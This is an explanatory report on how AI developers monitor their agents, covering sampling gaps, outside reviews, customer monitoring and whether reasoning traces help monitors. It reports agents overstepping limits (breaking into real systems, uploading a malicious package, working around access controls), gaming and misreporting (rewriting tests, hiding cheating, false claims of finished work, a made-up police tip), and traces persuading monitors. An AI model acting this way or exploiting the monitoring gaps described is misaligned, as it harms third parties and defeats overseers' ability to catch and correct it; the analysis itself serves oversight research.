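Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations produced similar incidents on a smaller scale. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's description of three cases in which a Claude model went onto the internet during an evaluation and then gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic later added a fourth case. It found these incidents by reviewing stored transcripts.

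Anthropic's routine monitoring had little chance of finding the incidents. Diario TI reports that they were in traffic that the company only sampled, at a rate of 0.2%. If it picks transcripts at random at that rate, and 100 transcripts each contain an incident, it has about an 18% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.998^100).

| Transcripts containing an incident | Chance that the monitor reads at least one |
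|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 1,150 | 90% |

These figures hold only if the monitor recognises every incident it reads. If it recognises only half, the chance of catching an incident in 100 transcripts falls to just under 10%.

The odds improve if Anthropic samples individual calls to the model instead of whole transcripts. With ten calls in each of 100 transcripts, it has about an 86% chance of reading at least one call, but that call might come before the agent has done anything wrong. If there are only a handful of break-ins, sampling at this rate will very likely miss them all.

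The other case that Anthropic took a long time to find was less dangerous. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the form for tips. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case and remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

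Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the department called the delay "unacceptable". The tip did no harm that the police know of, because their system marked it as spam and it never reached investigators.

More coverage alone might not have caught this. Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that only checked the model's actions against those instructions could have found nothing wrong. It would have needed a broader instruction to look for deception, or enough judgement to flag a made-up witness statement to the police even if no instruction prohibited it.

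The incident also raises a question about which models companies monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrate their monitoring on frontier models, which makes sense for catching sabotage or sophisticated hacking. But a small model can still send a false report to the police, and Anthropic's August announcement about wider monitoring concerned its frontier models.

The police tip was one of several actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October after an internal review. Its models had also exploited basic coding flaws, got around requirements for access tokens or fees, and used short web addresses to avoid other limits. In another case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the company attributes most of this to "persistence",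 meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. OpenAI also gave persistence as one cause of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says the newly disclosed actions had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

### What outside reviewers found

All the incidents above became known after something had gone wrong. Three outside reviews of the monitoring each found gaps in what the companies covered.

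METR conducted the earliest of these assessments for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR concluded that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. As part of this work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and found a software error that had left one class of agent calls unreviewed. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

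METR also concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company. The July attack fits that conclusion. Hundreds of agents coordinated it for days without much success at hiding it, but OpenAI was not investigating them at the time. Once OpenAI did investigate, it identified them within about a day, so METR's finding is reassuring only if the company has a reason to start looking.

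METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, starting the day after the company linked its agents to Hugging Face. They assessed the system as it stood up to 21 July. Diario TI reports that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The system also did not yet run a check when an agent summarised its earlier work.

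OpenAI left a larger gap by excluding some traffic from monitoring. The reviewers estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from GPT-5.5-level and stronger models was eligible, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. If the monitors also missed a tenth of all eligible traffic, they would have reviewed roughly 68% to 85% of the total. This range is uncertain because the 10% estimate covered only Codex traffic. It is still far more than Anthropic's 0.2% sample, but an agent's riskiest work could fall in the unmonitored part.

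Diario TI also reports that METR, in its October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, agreed that the risk was low but thought this was mostly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. METR found areas with reduced coverage and human review that happened days late. If METR is right, the protection will weaken as the models become more capable, unless the monitoring improves too.

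All three reviews found weaknesses that could have let an agent evade or disable some monitoring, although METR thought this would be very hard for the models available in early 2026.

OpenAI says it has used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that OpenAI had told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A week later METR corrected its announcement because one fix was still in progress. The reviewers also did not test the expanded system, so the coverage figures published since then come only from OpenAI.

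### From an alert to a decision

Better coverage would have helped in nearly every case, but some of the delay came after someone had been notified. Anthropic's human reviewers were days behind. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the June alert and chose to let the run continue.

Some incidents need faster review than others. Telling Philadelphia about the false tip the next day would still have been useful, and a review by then could have stopped the automated process before it visited more sites. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of a single system to having administrative access across several in less than 13 hours. A reviewer who read that transcript two days later could only have helped with the clean-up.

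OpenAI's August plan tries to change how staff respond to alerts as well as what the monitors read. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Teams that receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also defining which kinds of misalignment staff must escalate, to whom, and who may order a pause. This addresses the failure of early July, when some employees knew about the message board but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance.

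The rule only works if someone receives the alert. In August OpenAI said its most severe alerts would page a responder at any hour. By October only alerts about frontier training did so. The first theft of data from Hugging Face took place during an evaluation, late on a Friday evening California time. If the first alert had come only then and waited for working hours, the responder would have opened it on Monday 13 July, after the agents had gained administrative access.

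Anthropic shut down the process that sent the false tip, began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and cut off Claude's internet access in all internal testing. According to AFP, the company will not restore access until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these".

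## Who reads the reasoning produced for customers?

When a customer gives GPT-6 Astra a task that involves tools, an automated OpenAI monitor usually reads the model's reasoning trace, but OpenAI's staff don't routinely see the cases it flags. The business that built the product normally can't read the raw trace. A person who follows up a flag therefore often has to work without the text that triggered it.

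### Misuse by the user and misbehaviour by the model

A developer can scan customer traffic for misuse, where a person tries to get the model's help to do harm, and for misalignment, where the model does something that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats these as separate routes to serious harm from cyberattacks and describes separate safeguards for each.

OpenAI counters misuse by training the model to refuse, running safety classifiers while the model works, and looking for abusers afterwards. It applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk and gives the monitors of those accounts more context. Evidence of misuse is often in what the user writes, so a scanner can find much of it without reading the model's reasoning.

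Misalignment is harder to detect from the user's messages. Suppose the invoice agent belongs to an accounting-software company that rents its model from OpenAI. The company's request to repair the program is innocent, so a misuse scanner would find nothing wrong with it, but a misalignment monitor could still detect the agent's misalignment from its trace and actions.

The two kinds of safeguard overlap when a misaligned agent does something that would be abuse if a user had asked for it. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public service in July 2026 would have prevented it. These probably included its cyber classifiers, which can block an attack whether a user or the agent initiated it. If OpenAI is right, its customers' agents were better controlled that month than the agents in its own evaluation. The same classifiers would not have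 flagged the invoice agent.

Anthropic also scans for misuse, using classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In August it announced wider monitoring for misalignment, but this concerned its internal work, so customers can't infer from it that anyone checks their agents for unrequested actions. The monitor that Google DeepMind disclosed was a prototype for coding agents.

### Which requests OpenAI's monitor reads

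OpenAI brought misalignment monitoring to its customers with the release of Astra. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, the company said it had added monitoring to "all tool-using inference" in Astra's external deployment, at significant computing cost. (Inference is the running of a model after training.)

Diario TI reports that the system monitors outside tool use only for models above the critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Astra was the first such model, so a customer who picks an older or smaller model to save money would not have this monitoring.

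Coverage also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Programs send requests through an API (application programming interface), and OpenAI offers more than one. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, gives the following rules for the models the system covers.

| Type of request | Does the monitor read it? | Can the monitor stop the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
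| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | No, but it can send an alert |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

The three features in the first row help OpenAI recognise that a request continues an earlier conversation. Persisted reasoning carries the trace from one call to the next, a WebSocket keeps a connection open between calls, and compaction shortens earlier work in a long session. Without any of them, the customer's program may resend the history with each call. OpenAI can still flag what it reads, but it can't reliably identify the next request in that conversation and refuse it.

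The last row seems to conflict with the word "all". Programmers have long been able to give models tools through Chat Completions, so unless OpenAI prevents this for Astra, the monitor doesn't cover some tool use. Other safety checks still apply to Chat Completions, but a business could lose this protection just because its programmers never moved to the newer interface.

OpenAI's help page for users, *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, lists only the requests in the first row as monitored, which is narrower coverage than the programmers' guide describes. The help page may be out of date, or OpenAI may have meant to list only the requests it can stop. A customer in the second row therefore can't be sure that anything reads its agents' reasoning.

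Even a request that the monitor reads may contain misbehaviour that it isn't designed to catch. It checks whether an agent has understood its instructions in consequential situations. OpenAI's examples are sending or opening sensitive data and making destructive changes. The invoice agent changed one figure in a test file, which anyone could change back. The monitor might reasonably not flag that, so the lack of an alert doesn't show the accounting company that the repair was honest.

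Astra's lower monitorability probably affects the customer system too, because OpenAI modelled that system on its internal monitors, which it found Astra could sometimes evade. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors. In ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke fewer rules than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's human reviewers routinely receive flags on internal work but not on customers' traffic, according to Diario TI. With customers, the system can instead pause the conversation and leave the decision to the user.

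In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can usually open the monitor's findings, compare them with what the agent was supposed to do, and let the agent continue. The monitor stays on and can pause the same chat again. On the API, a stopped conversation can't resume, and OpenAI suggests that businesses build a way for someone to review what the agent did.

Asking the user makes sense because someone at the accounting company knows whether it has just adopted a new rounding rule, while a reviewer at OpenAI would have to guess. But the user sees an explanation of the flag, not the raw trace, and may be in a hurry to finish the work. OpenAI also loses a chance to learn from the case. If the monitor makes the same mistake for hundreds of customers, each may dismiss it separately, and no reviewer at OpenAI will have read any of the conversations.

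The monitor works asynchronously, as it does internally. If an agent deletes customer records at 10:05 and the monitor flags the deletion at 10:07, the block prevents the next step but doesn't restore the records. OpenAI warns programmers about this and tells them that an alert marked "paused" confirms only that the system registered a block, not that the work has stopped. In many products the customer's own software carries out the actions the model requests, so that software has to stop too.

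A business can have OpenAI send alerts to its own server through automatic messages called webhooks. It has to set these up separately for each API project and for its ChatGPT and Codex workspace, where only a workspace owner can do it. The monitor can't stop conversations for requests in the second row of the table, so if the business hasn't set up a webhook, an agent can keep working after the monitor flags a conversation, and nobody receives an alert.

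The message contains little more than an alert number. The customer's program uses that number to fetch a general category for the concern and the identifiers of the affected request, then has to find the matching session in the customer's own records. A customer that keeps no records of its agents' actions will have trouble acting on the alert. OpenAI says the alerts are not a complete audit history.

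Control Room, OpenAI's faster means of stopping a model, doesn't cover customers. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it runs across the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI says this is because its customer-facing infrastructure is more centralised and already has systems for taking a model out of service. Those systems would be useful if a model turned out to be dangerous in general, but they are poorly suited to stopping a single bad session, since they would interrupt everyone else using the model.

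Outsiders have not yet examined the customer monitor either. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments will focus on "training and internal use". For some time, therefore, probably only OpenAI will test how many violations the customer monitor catches.

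### When a contract forbids keeping the text

A company that monitors its own staff's agents mostly reads its own information, but when it monitors customers, it reads their information, which may include patient records or unpublished accounts. In *Beyond Training*, a review of ways to govern AI models in use, Ansari (2026) observes that monitoring each query directly affects users' privacy, whereas monitoring a training run doesn't.

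OpenAI offers some API customers a contract term called Zero Data Retention. Under it, the company doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026). It may still keep images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review and reporting. Automated checks run on each request as it is processed, but the term rules out most later reading by people or better software.

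This makes a flag harder to follow up. The monitor may have less context. When it stops a zero-retention chat, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation or let the user resume, and the reason field in the business's alert may be empty. The accounting company might learn only that something in one session looked wrong.

The trace would be little help at that point, because the customer has it only in encrypted form and OpenAI presumably hasn't kept a copy. Unless the customer sends the encrypted text back, perhaps no one can read the reasoning that the monitor flagged.

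Zero retention also affects what OpenAI can learn about its models. One of the company's three ways of measuring alignment is to study how its models behave in production. Studies that need stored conversations presumably have to leave out customers with zero retention, although these may well include the businesses with the most sensitive work.

Checking each request on its own can also miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking pieces. One request might ask who works in a company's finance department, another for an email in the style of its director, and a third for a page that looks like its login screen. A security trainer might need any of these, but together they look like preparation for fraud. A monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect that pattern.

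In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to deal with this. It analyses related requests together while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. In a planned version, the text would stay on OpenAI's infrastructure instead, encrypted with keys the customer controls. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, OpenAI receives a signal showing the type of activity. Even then, its staff can't open the conversation, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical paper.

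The system would let software read more while OpenAI's employees read nothing, which is attractive to a hospital or a bank, but it would also make mistakes harder to find. Suppose a security firm tests a client's network with permission and the software flags this as a cyberattack. OpenAI could act on the flag but couldn't read the text to check whether it was right. To appeal, the firm would have to investigate and send evidence. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI has given few details about how it will handle such false positives.

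False negatives are a bigger problem, because a missed case doesn't lead to an appeal and a customer who is misusing the model won't volunteer the evidence. OpenAI would have to estimate how much the system misses by using artificial examples or text that customers agree to share. OpenAI also presents the system as a way to find misuse, so the system may do little about an agent that goes wrong while working for an honest customer.

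These are OpenAI's terms, so a business that rents a model from Anthropic or Google would have to check what that company keeps and who may read it.

### Anthropic's unfiltered channel

Stored text allowed Anthropic to investigate the failure of its biological-weapons filters on the platforms where outside workers rate its models. These workers were not customers, but many of their conversations must have looked like customers' conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and the great majority could talk to the models freely instead of only rating prepared answers. In the eleven months the filters were off, the workers produced about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each.

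The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even attackers in the lower tier of its classification. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

Once it found the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during those eleven months.

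| Result of the search | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Left for staff to read | 62 |

Staff read the 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5, because people read only 92 transcripts. The search also covered only what the humans wrote, which is a sensible place to look for someone seeking help with a weapon but would not have revealed a model misbehaving on its own initiative.

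The gap probably lasted so long because a filter that is switched off produces no alerts, just like a working filter that has found nothing. To tell them apart, a company has to compare the traffic reaching the filter from each channel with the total traffic on that channel. It also has to keep track of which channels exist. Anthropic didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, and it later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from very low to low.

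An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key, the password a program uses to reach a model, and were using Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, the models they used included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but this access had been possible for several weeks. After finding the filter gap, the company said other problems of the same kind were more likely to exist than it had thought.

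A developer could not do the same clean-up for a zero-retention customer. If it discovered that a filter had been off for eleven months, it would have no transcripts to reread. Something like Private Safety Processing could make the clean-up possible again if the customer had kept the text and the software could still access it.

### What a business customer can read

The raw reasoning trace is the most useful thing a business customer could receive, but developers of closed models tend to withhold it, partly to protect it from competitors. How much the customer can check for itself depends on what it gets instead.

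| What the customer receives | Where this happens | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Open-weight models that the customer runs | The model's stated reasons against its actions |
| Summary | OpenAI's closed models, on request | The general approach, as far as the summary is accurate |
| Encrypted block | OpenAI's zero-retention customers | Nothing about the content |
| Token count only | OpenAI's closed models, if the customer asks for no summary | How much reasoning it has paid for |

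Developers have differed over time in how much of a model's reasoning they show customers. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, compares them in the period when o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Anthropic then showed the full trace, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed every user the raw trace of its R1 model. OpenAI showed a summary, whereas programmers using the earlier o1 had paid for the reasoning without seeing any of it. Several generations of models have come out since, so this comparison doesn't show what Anthropic or DeepSeek returns today.

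A summary is hard to rely on as evidence because the customer can't compare it with the original. Asimov's Addendum pointed out that outsiders had no tool for testing how faithful a summary was. A business could find an invented action by checking the summary against its own action log, but it couldn't find a missing motive this way. The invoice agent's accurate but uninformative summary, for example, would match the log.

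The customer has the database, the network logs and the finished product, and it can find out what the invoice should have come to. The developer sees only the parts of this that the agent or the customer's program sends back to the model. So the accounting company could discover that the total is wrong, and OpenAI's software could find the cause in the model's reasoning, but the two companies would have to connect these findings through an alert that names at most a category.

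### Companies that hold every trace

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has every raw trace. It can keep the traces for as long as its own privacy rules allow and have a monitor check each action beforehand. After an incident, it can use a better model to search the old traces, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with theirs. It can also use activation probes.

However, a business that runs an open-weight model itself can't count on the developer to monitor it. If the accounting company installs gpt-oss and never sets up a monitor, the invoice agent's admission will go unread, or be lost if the company doesn't save the traces. A business may choose an open-weight model for its price or privacy without thinking about oversight.

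Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from a broader survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. He found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have no more than moderate skill. Further training can also remove safeguards that a developer built into an open-weight model.

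### The market for monitoring tools

A growing number of suppliers sell businesses tools for monitoring their agents. According to Inc. Russia, the American start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with agent monitoring, and three suppliers, Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs, have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The article puts the number of agents in the July incident at about 12,000, ten times METR's count, so its other figures deserve some caution. The funding figures also reflect what investors expect rather than whether businesses read their agents' reasoning, since a business may buy such a tool to track errors and never use it to read a trace.

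Some of the tools could fill gaps in the developers' monitoring. Watcher, which Apollo Research released in February 2026, checks the actions of a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex before they happen. A fast filter passes anything suspicious to a more specialised check, which can block the action or ask a person to approve it. Unlike OpenAI's asynchronous monitor, Watcher can act before an agent deletes a file or sends out data. It would probably have more trouble with the invoice agent, because editing a test is normal for a coding agent.

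Goodfire's product, Silico, uses activation probes, whose signals are harder for a model to fake than its outward behaviour. A customer could use such probes on an open-weight model, but would need the developer to provide access to a closed model's activations.

Specialists disagree about how much a business should rely on reasoning traces. Zack Korman, who runs the monitoring company Embroidery, considers them the most reliable sign of trouble and compares a model that writes down its plan to malware that announces itself. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the July traces support it. The technology blogger Simon Willison would rather trust detailed network logs and conventional analysis, because a model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. Avery Pennarun, the head of the networking company Tailscale, says businesses should control agents' access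 by the same principles they already apply to people.

Willison's and Pennarun's advice is easier for a business that rents a closed model to follow. The business can't read the raw trace, but it can limit which systems the agent may reach, record every connection, and require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible. Those measures could stop an agent from deleting the company's invoices, but somebody would still have to read the edit to catch the agent that changed a test to hide a one-penny difference.

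## Does a monitor catch more when it reads the reasoning?

A monitor usually catches more when it reads the reasoning. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, a monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of two kinds of cheating, while one that read only its actions caught 60%. But in two cases from 2026, a monitor missed more when it read the reasoning. In at least one of them, the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing was wrong.

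### Catching cheats on coding tasks

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) gave the best early evidence for reading traces. OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model of the time on coding tasks, rewarding it for making all of a program's tests pass. GPT-4o, a weaker model, checked for cheating during training. One version of this monitor was given the agent's trace, tool calls and outputs, while the other was given only the tool calls and outputs.

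The agent had discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Once the researchers knew about the tricks, they could find them with a simple text search and use the results to check the monitors' accuracy.

| Trick | Caught without the trace | Caught with the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
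| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor without the trace could see the code but still missed two-fifths of the cases. A command that ends a program, like an edit to an invoice test, can have a legitimate purpose, and the trace often made clear whether it did.

Better detection didn't bring many more false alarms. About 77% of the cases flagged with the trace involved one of the two tricks, compared with 81% of those flagged without it. Some of the rest were probably other kinds of cheating, since the text search could find only these two tricks.

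The monitor also found cheats that worked only on particular tasks. Some agents decompiled leftover files that contained the solution, and others wrote their own version of a software library to get around its checks. The researchers say they came across few cheats that the monitor had missed, but they hadn't looked systematically. The 95% figure applies to two tricks they already knew about, so the rate for all cheating could be lower.

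### Penalising suspect thoughts

If a monitor can spot a plan to cheat, punishing the agent for having one seems natural. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced model. They told the model not to edit the tests but left it able to, and they counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The invoice agent's change from £10.05 to £10.04 would meet that definition.

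Without a penalty, the agent cheated more as training went on, and was open about it. By halfway through, a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly every case. The researchers then changed the reward so that the agent had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. It cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. One example is the agent that wrote "Nothing problematic here" before disabling a test's check.

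Early in training, the penalty had only helped. A company might hope to stop at that point, but it would need another way to measure cheating to know when, because a monitor flags equally little whether an agent has given up its plans to cheat or is hiding them.

The researchers acknowledge that such crude cheats got past the monitor only because it couldn't see the agent's actions. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a trace that a developer has trained to look innocent, but it doesn't show how well such an agent could deceive a monitor that also saw the edited test.

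Baker and colleagues advised developers not to train against traces, even if this makes a model somewhat less capable or more expensive to run, although developers have commercial reasons to do otherwise. Developers can also train against traces by accident. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic did this to Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of its training episodes. This makes a clean trace from that model less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model learned to hide anything.

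### OpenAI's broader tests

Two tricks in one training run are limited evidence for a general claim. In December 2025 OpenAI published a much wider set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. The set has 13 evaluations with 24 environments in all, and the monitor was usually GPT-5 Thinking.

Nobody can directly observe why a model gave an answer, so the researchers needed tasks where they could work out what a good monitor should find. In some, they changed one thing in the agent's instructions, for example by adding that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the agent then chose D more often, the hint must have influenced it, and the monitor should find signs of that influence. Other tasks could be solved in only a few ways. One asked for the speed of a short-lived particle that travels a kilometre before it decays. Answering correctly takes some relativity,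 so the monitor should find relativity in the reasoning. The researchers also used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so if the tests passed, the agent had cheated.

The researchers scored each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of harmless cases it didn't flag. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. Unlike some common measures, this score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another.

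A monitor with a high score can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of transcripts with violations and 99% of those without, for a score of 0.98, and one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation. In 100,000 transcripts, it would catch 99 of the 100 violations and raise 999 false alarms. Guan and colleagues didn't adjust their monitors to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. They say false alarms from similar monitors had not been a big bottleneck on internal Codex traffic, though OpenAI later limited its alerts because of false alarms.

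The scoring of the hint tasks is also lenient. In an example from the paper, an agent picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, so a monitor gets the full detection score if it flags 71% of the hinted answers. But in this example the hint determined 80 of the 85 points, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get the full score.

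Even so, a monitor that read only the reasoning trace did much better than one that saw only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything generally did best. Longer traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that asking the agents a follow-up question, such as whether they had done "something sketchy", also helped. Most of the benefit came from their new reasoning, because the agents were less forthcoming in their answers.

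The monitors did badly at catching flattery and lies about unfinished work. When an agent judged a personal quarrel more kindly because the user was involved, its trace seldom included the reason. The researchers also gave agents tasks whose tools had failed, and some agents claimed to have completed them. That kind of lie takes no planning, so an agent doesn't need to write about it first. The invoice agent told the same sort of lie when it claimed to have fixed the rounding problem, and a monitor might have missed it if the agent hadn't already given itself away over the test.

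OpenAI also checked whether ordinary training made reasoning traces less useful to a monitor. In two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the second run. Two runs aren't many, and OpenAI said larger-scale training might still reduce monitorability.

The researchers also deliberately made some models harder to monitor. When they rewarded one for reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict, its traces became much shorter and sometimes consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". The evaluations detected this change easily. But only one of the 13 detected the change in a model that OpenAI had rewarded for avoiding a few particular topics, so a developer with fewer evaluations might have missed it.

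The paper reports that in a few cases during training, an agent's final response included text that seemed written to win over the model grading its work. This text also fooled OpenAI's monitors.

### When reasoning persuades the monitor

A trace can also give false reasons for an answer. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded the models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often made up reasons why those answers were right. Later researchers found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so the low rates may overstate how much the traces left out, but this finding explains the made-up reasons less well.

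An incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows how this could affect a monitor. In one of the evaluations in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems, the model had to find a hidden string on a practice machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. It opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

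Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote in its trace that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later replayed the incident to new monitors that read traces and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have missed it, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation in which nobody could be harmed. The same monitors caught the other incidents.

The persuasion is possible because the harm an action does often depends on facts that the action doesn't reveal. Uploading a malicious package is an attack if it happens on the real internet, but a legitimate exercise on a copy of it. A monitor that sees only the package, the address and the server's replies will probably be suspicious. If it also reads the trace, it gets the answer of the very agent it is investigating about whether the upload is an attack or an exercise.

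In this case the answer was unreliable. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to think the system was real when Anthropic showed them the results of single steps without the history. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but found no sign that the model was trying to evade oversight. A reasoning trace can therefore apparently mislead a monitor even when the model doesn't intend it to.

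According to Diario TI, METR found that in an incident with Mythos 5, apparently the one described above, a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the reasoning trace and about 50% when it couldn't. The article doesn't give the total number of actions, and they all came from a single incident in which the model kept repeating the same excuse. The figures therefore show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is.

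### The British simulation

The other contrary result comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. In a security simulation, it had GPT-6.2 Astra review records in which the earlier GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also had the full trace. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card, the document released with a model, doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse with the full trace.

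If the monitor judged the same records both times and both percentages were rounded to whole numbers, there were at least 37 records, because no smaller number produces both percentages. With 37 records, the misses would have risen from 7 to 19. Chance alone would rarely produce that increase, unless many of the records were near copies of one another. We don't know whether the monitor also raised fewer false alarms when it had the trace. If it did, the result would be somewhat less bad.

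Persuasion is the most obvious explanation here too, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. A long trace might also have distracted the monitor from the one action that mattered, or the monitor may have accepted a statement that happened to be true. OpenAI found in November that six of its models wrote that they might be in a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes of real Codex use. If GPT-6 Astra wrote in AISI's simulation that none of it was real, it was right, and a monitor might have excused the violation for that reason. Mythos 5 made much the same claim when it was false, and a monitor can't tell from the reasoning alone which claim is true.

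| Case | Caught without the trace | Caught with the trace | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, 2025 | 60% | 95% | Uses of two known tricks over a whole training run |
| AISI simulation, 2026 | 81% | 49% | Records with a violation, number not given |
| Mythos 5 incident, 2026 | About 50% | About 1% | Actions in one incident, number not given |

The 2026 results don't invalidate the earlier ones. The 2025 agents mostly wrote that they were cheating, whereas Mythos 5 wrote justifications for its actions. Exame also mentions other recent tests in which reading the trace exposed problems that weren't visible in the actions. However, the two failures involved much more capable models than the 2025 successes did, and companies most need monitoring to work on those more capable models.

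### How well can a model control its own trace?

Mythos 5 misled the monitor, apparently without meaning to. A model that could shape its trace on purpose would be a bigger problem, so OpenAI measures controllability, which is how well a model can do this when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words that the problem naturally calls for.

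The 13 models that OpenAI tested followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing, but kept failing. Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and further training reduced it. Models followed the instructions only slightly more often when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for now, and promised to report controllability for future models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

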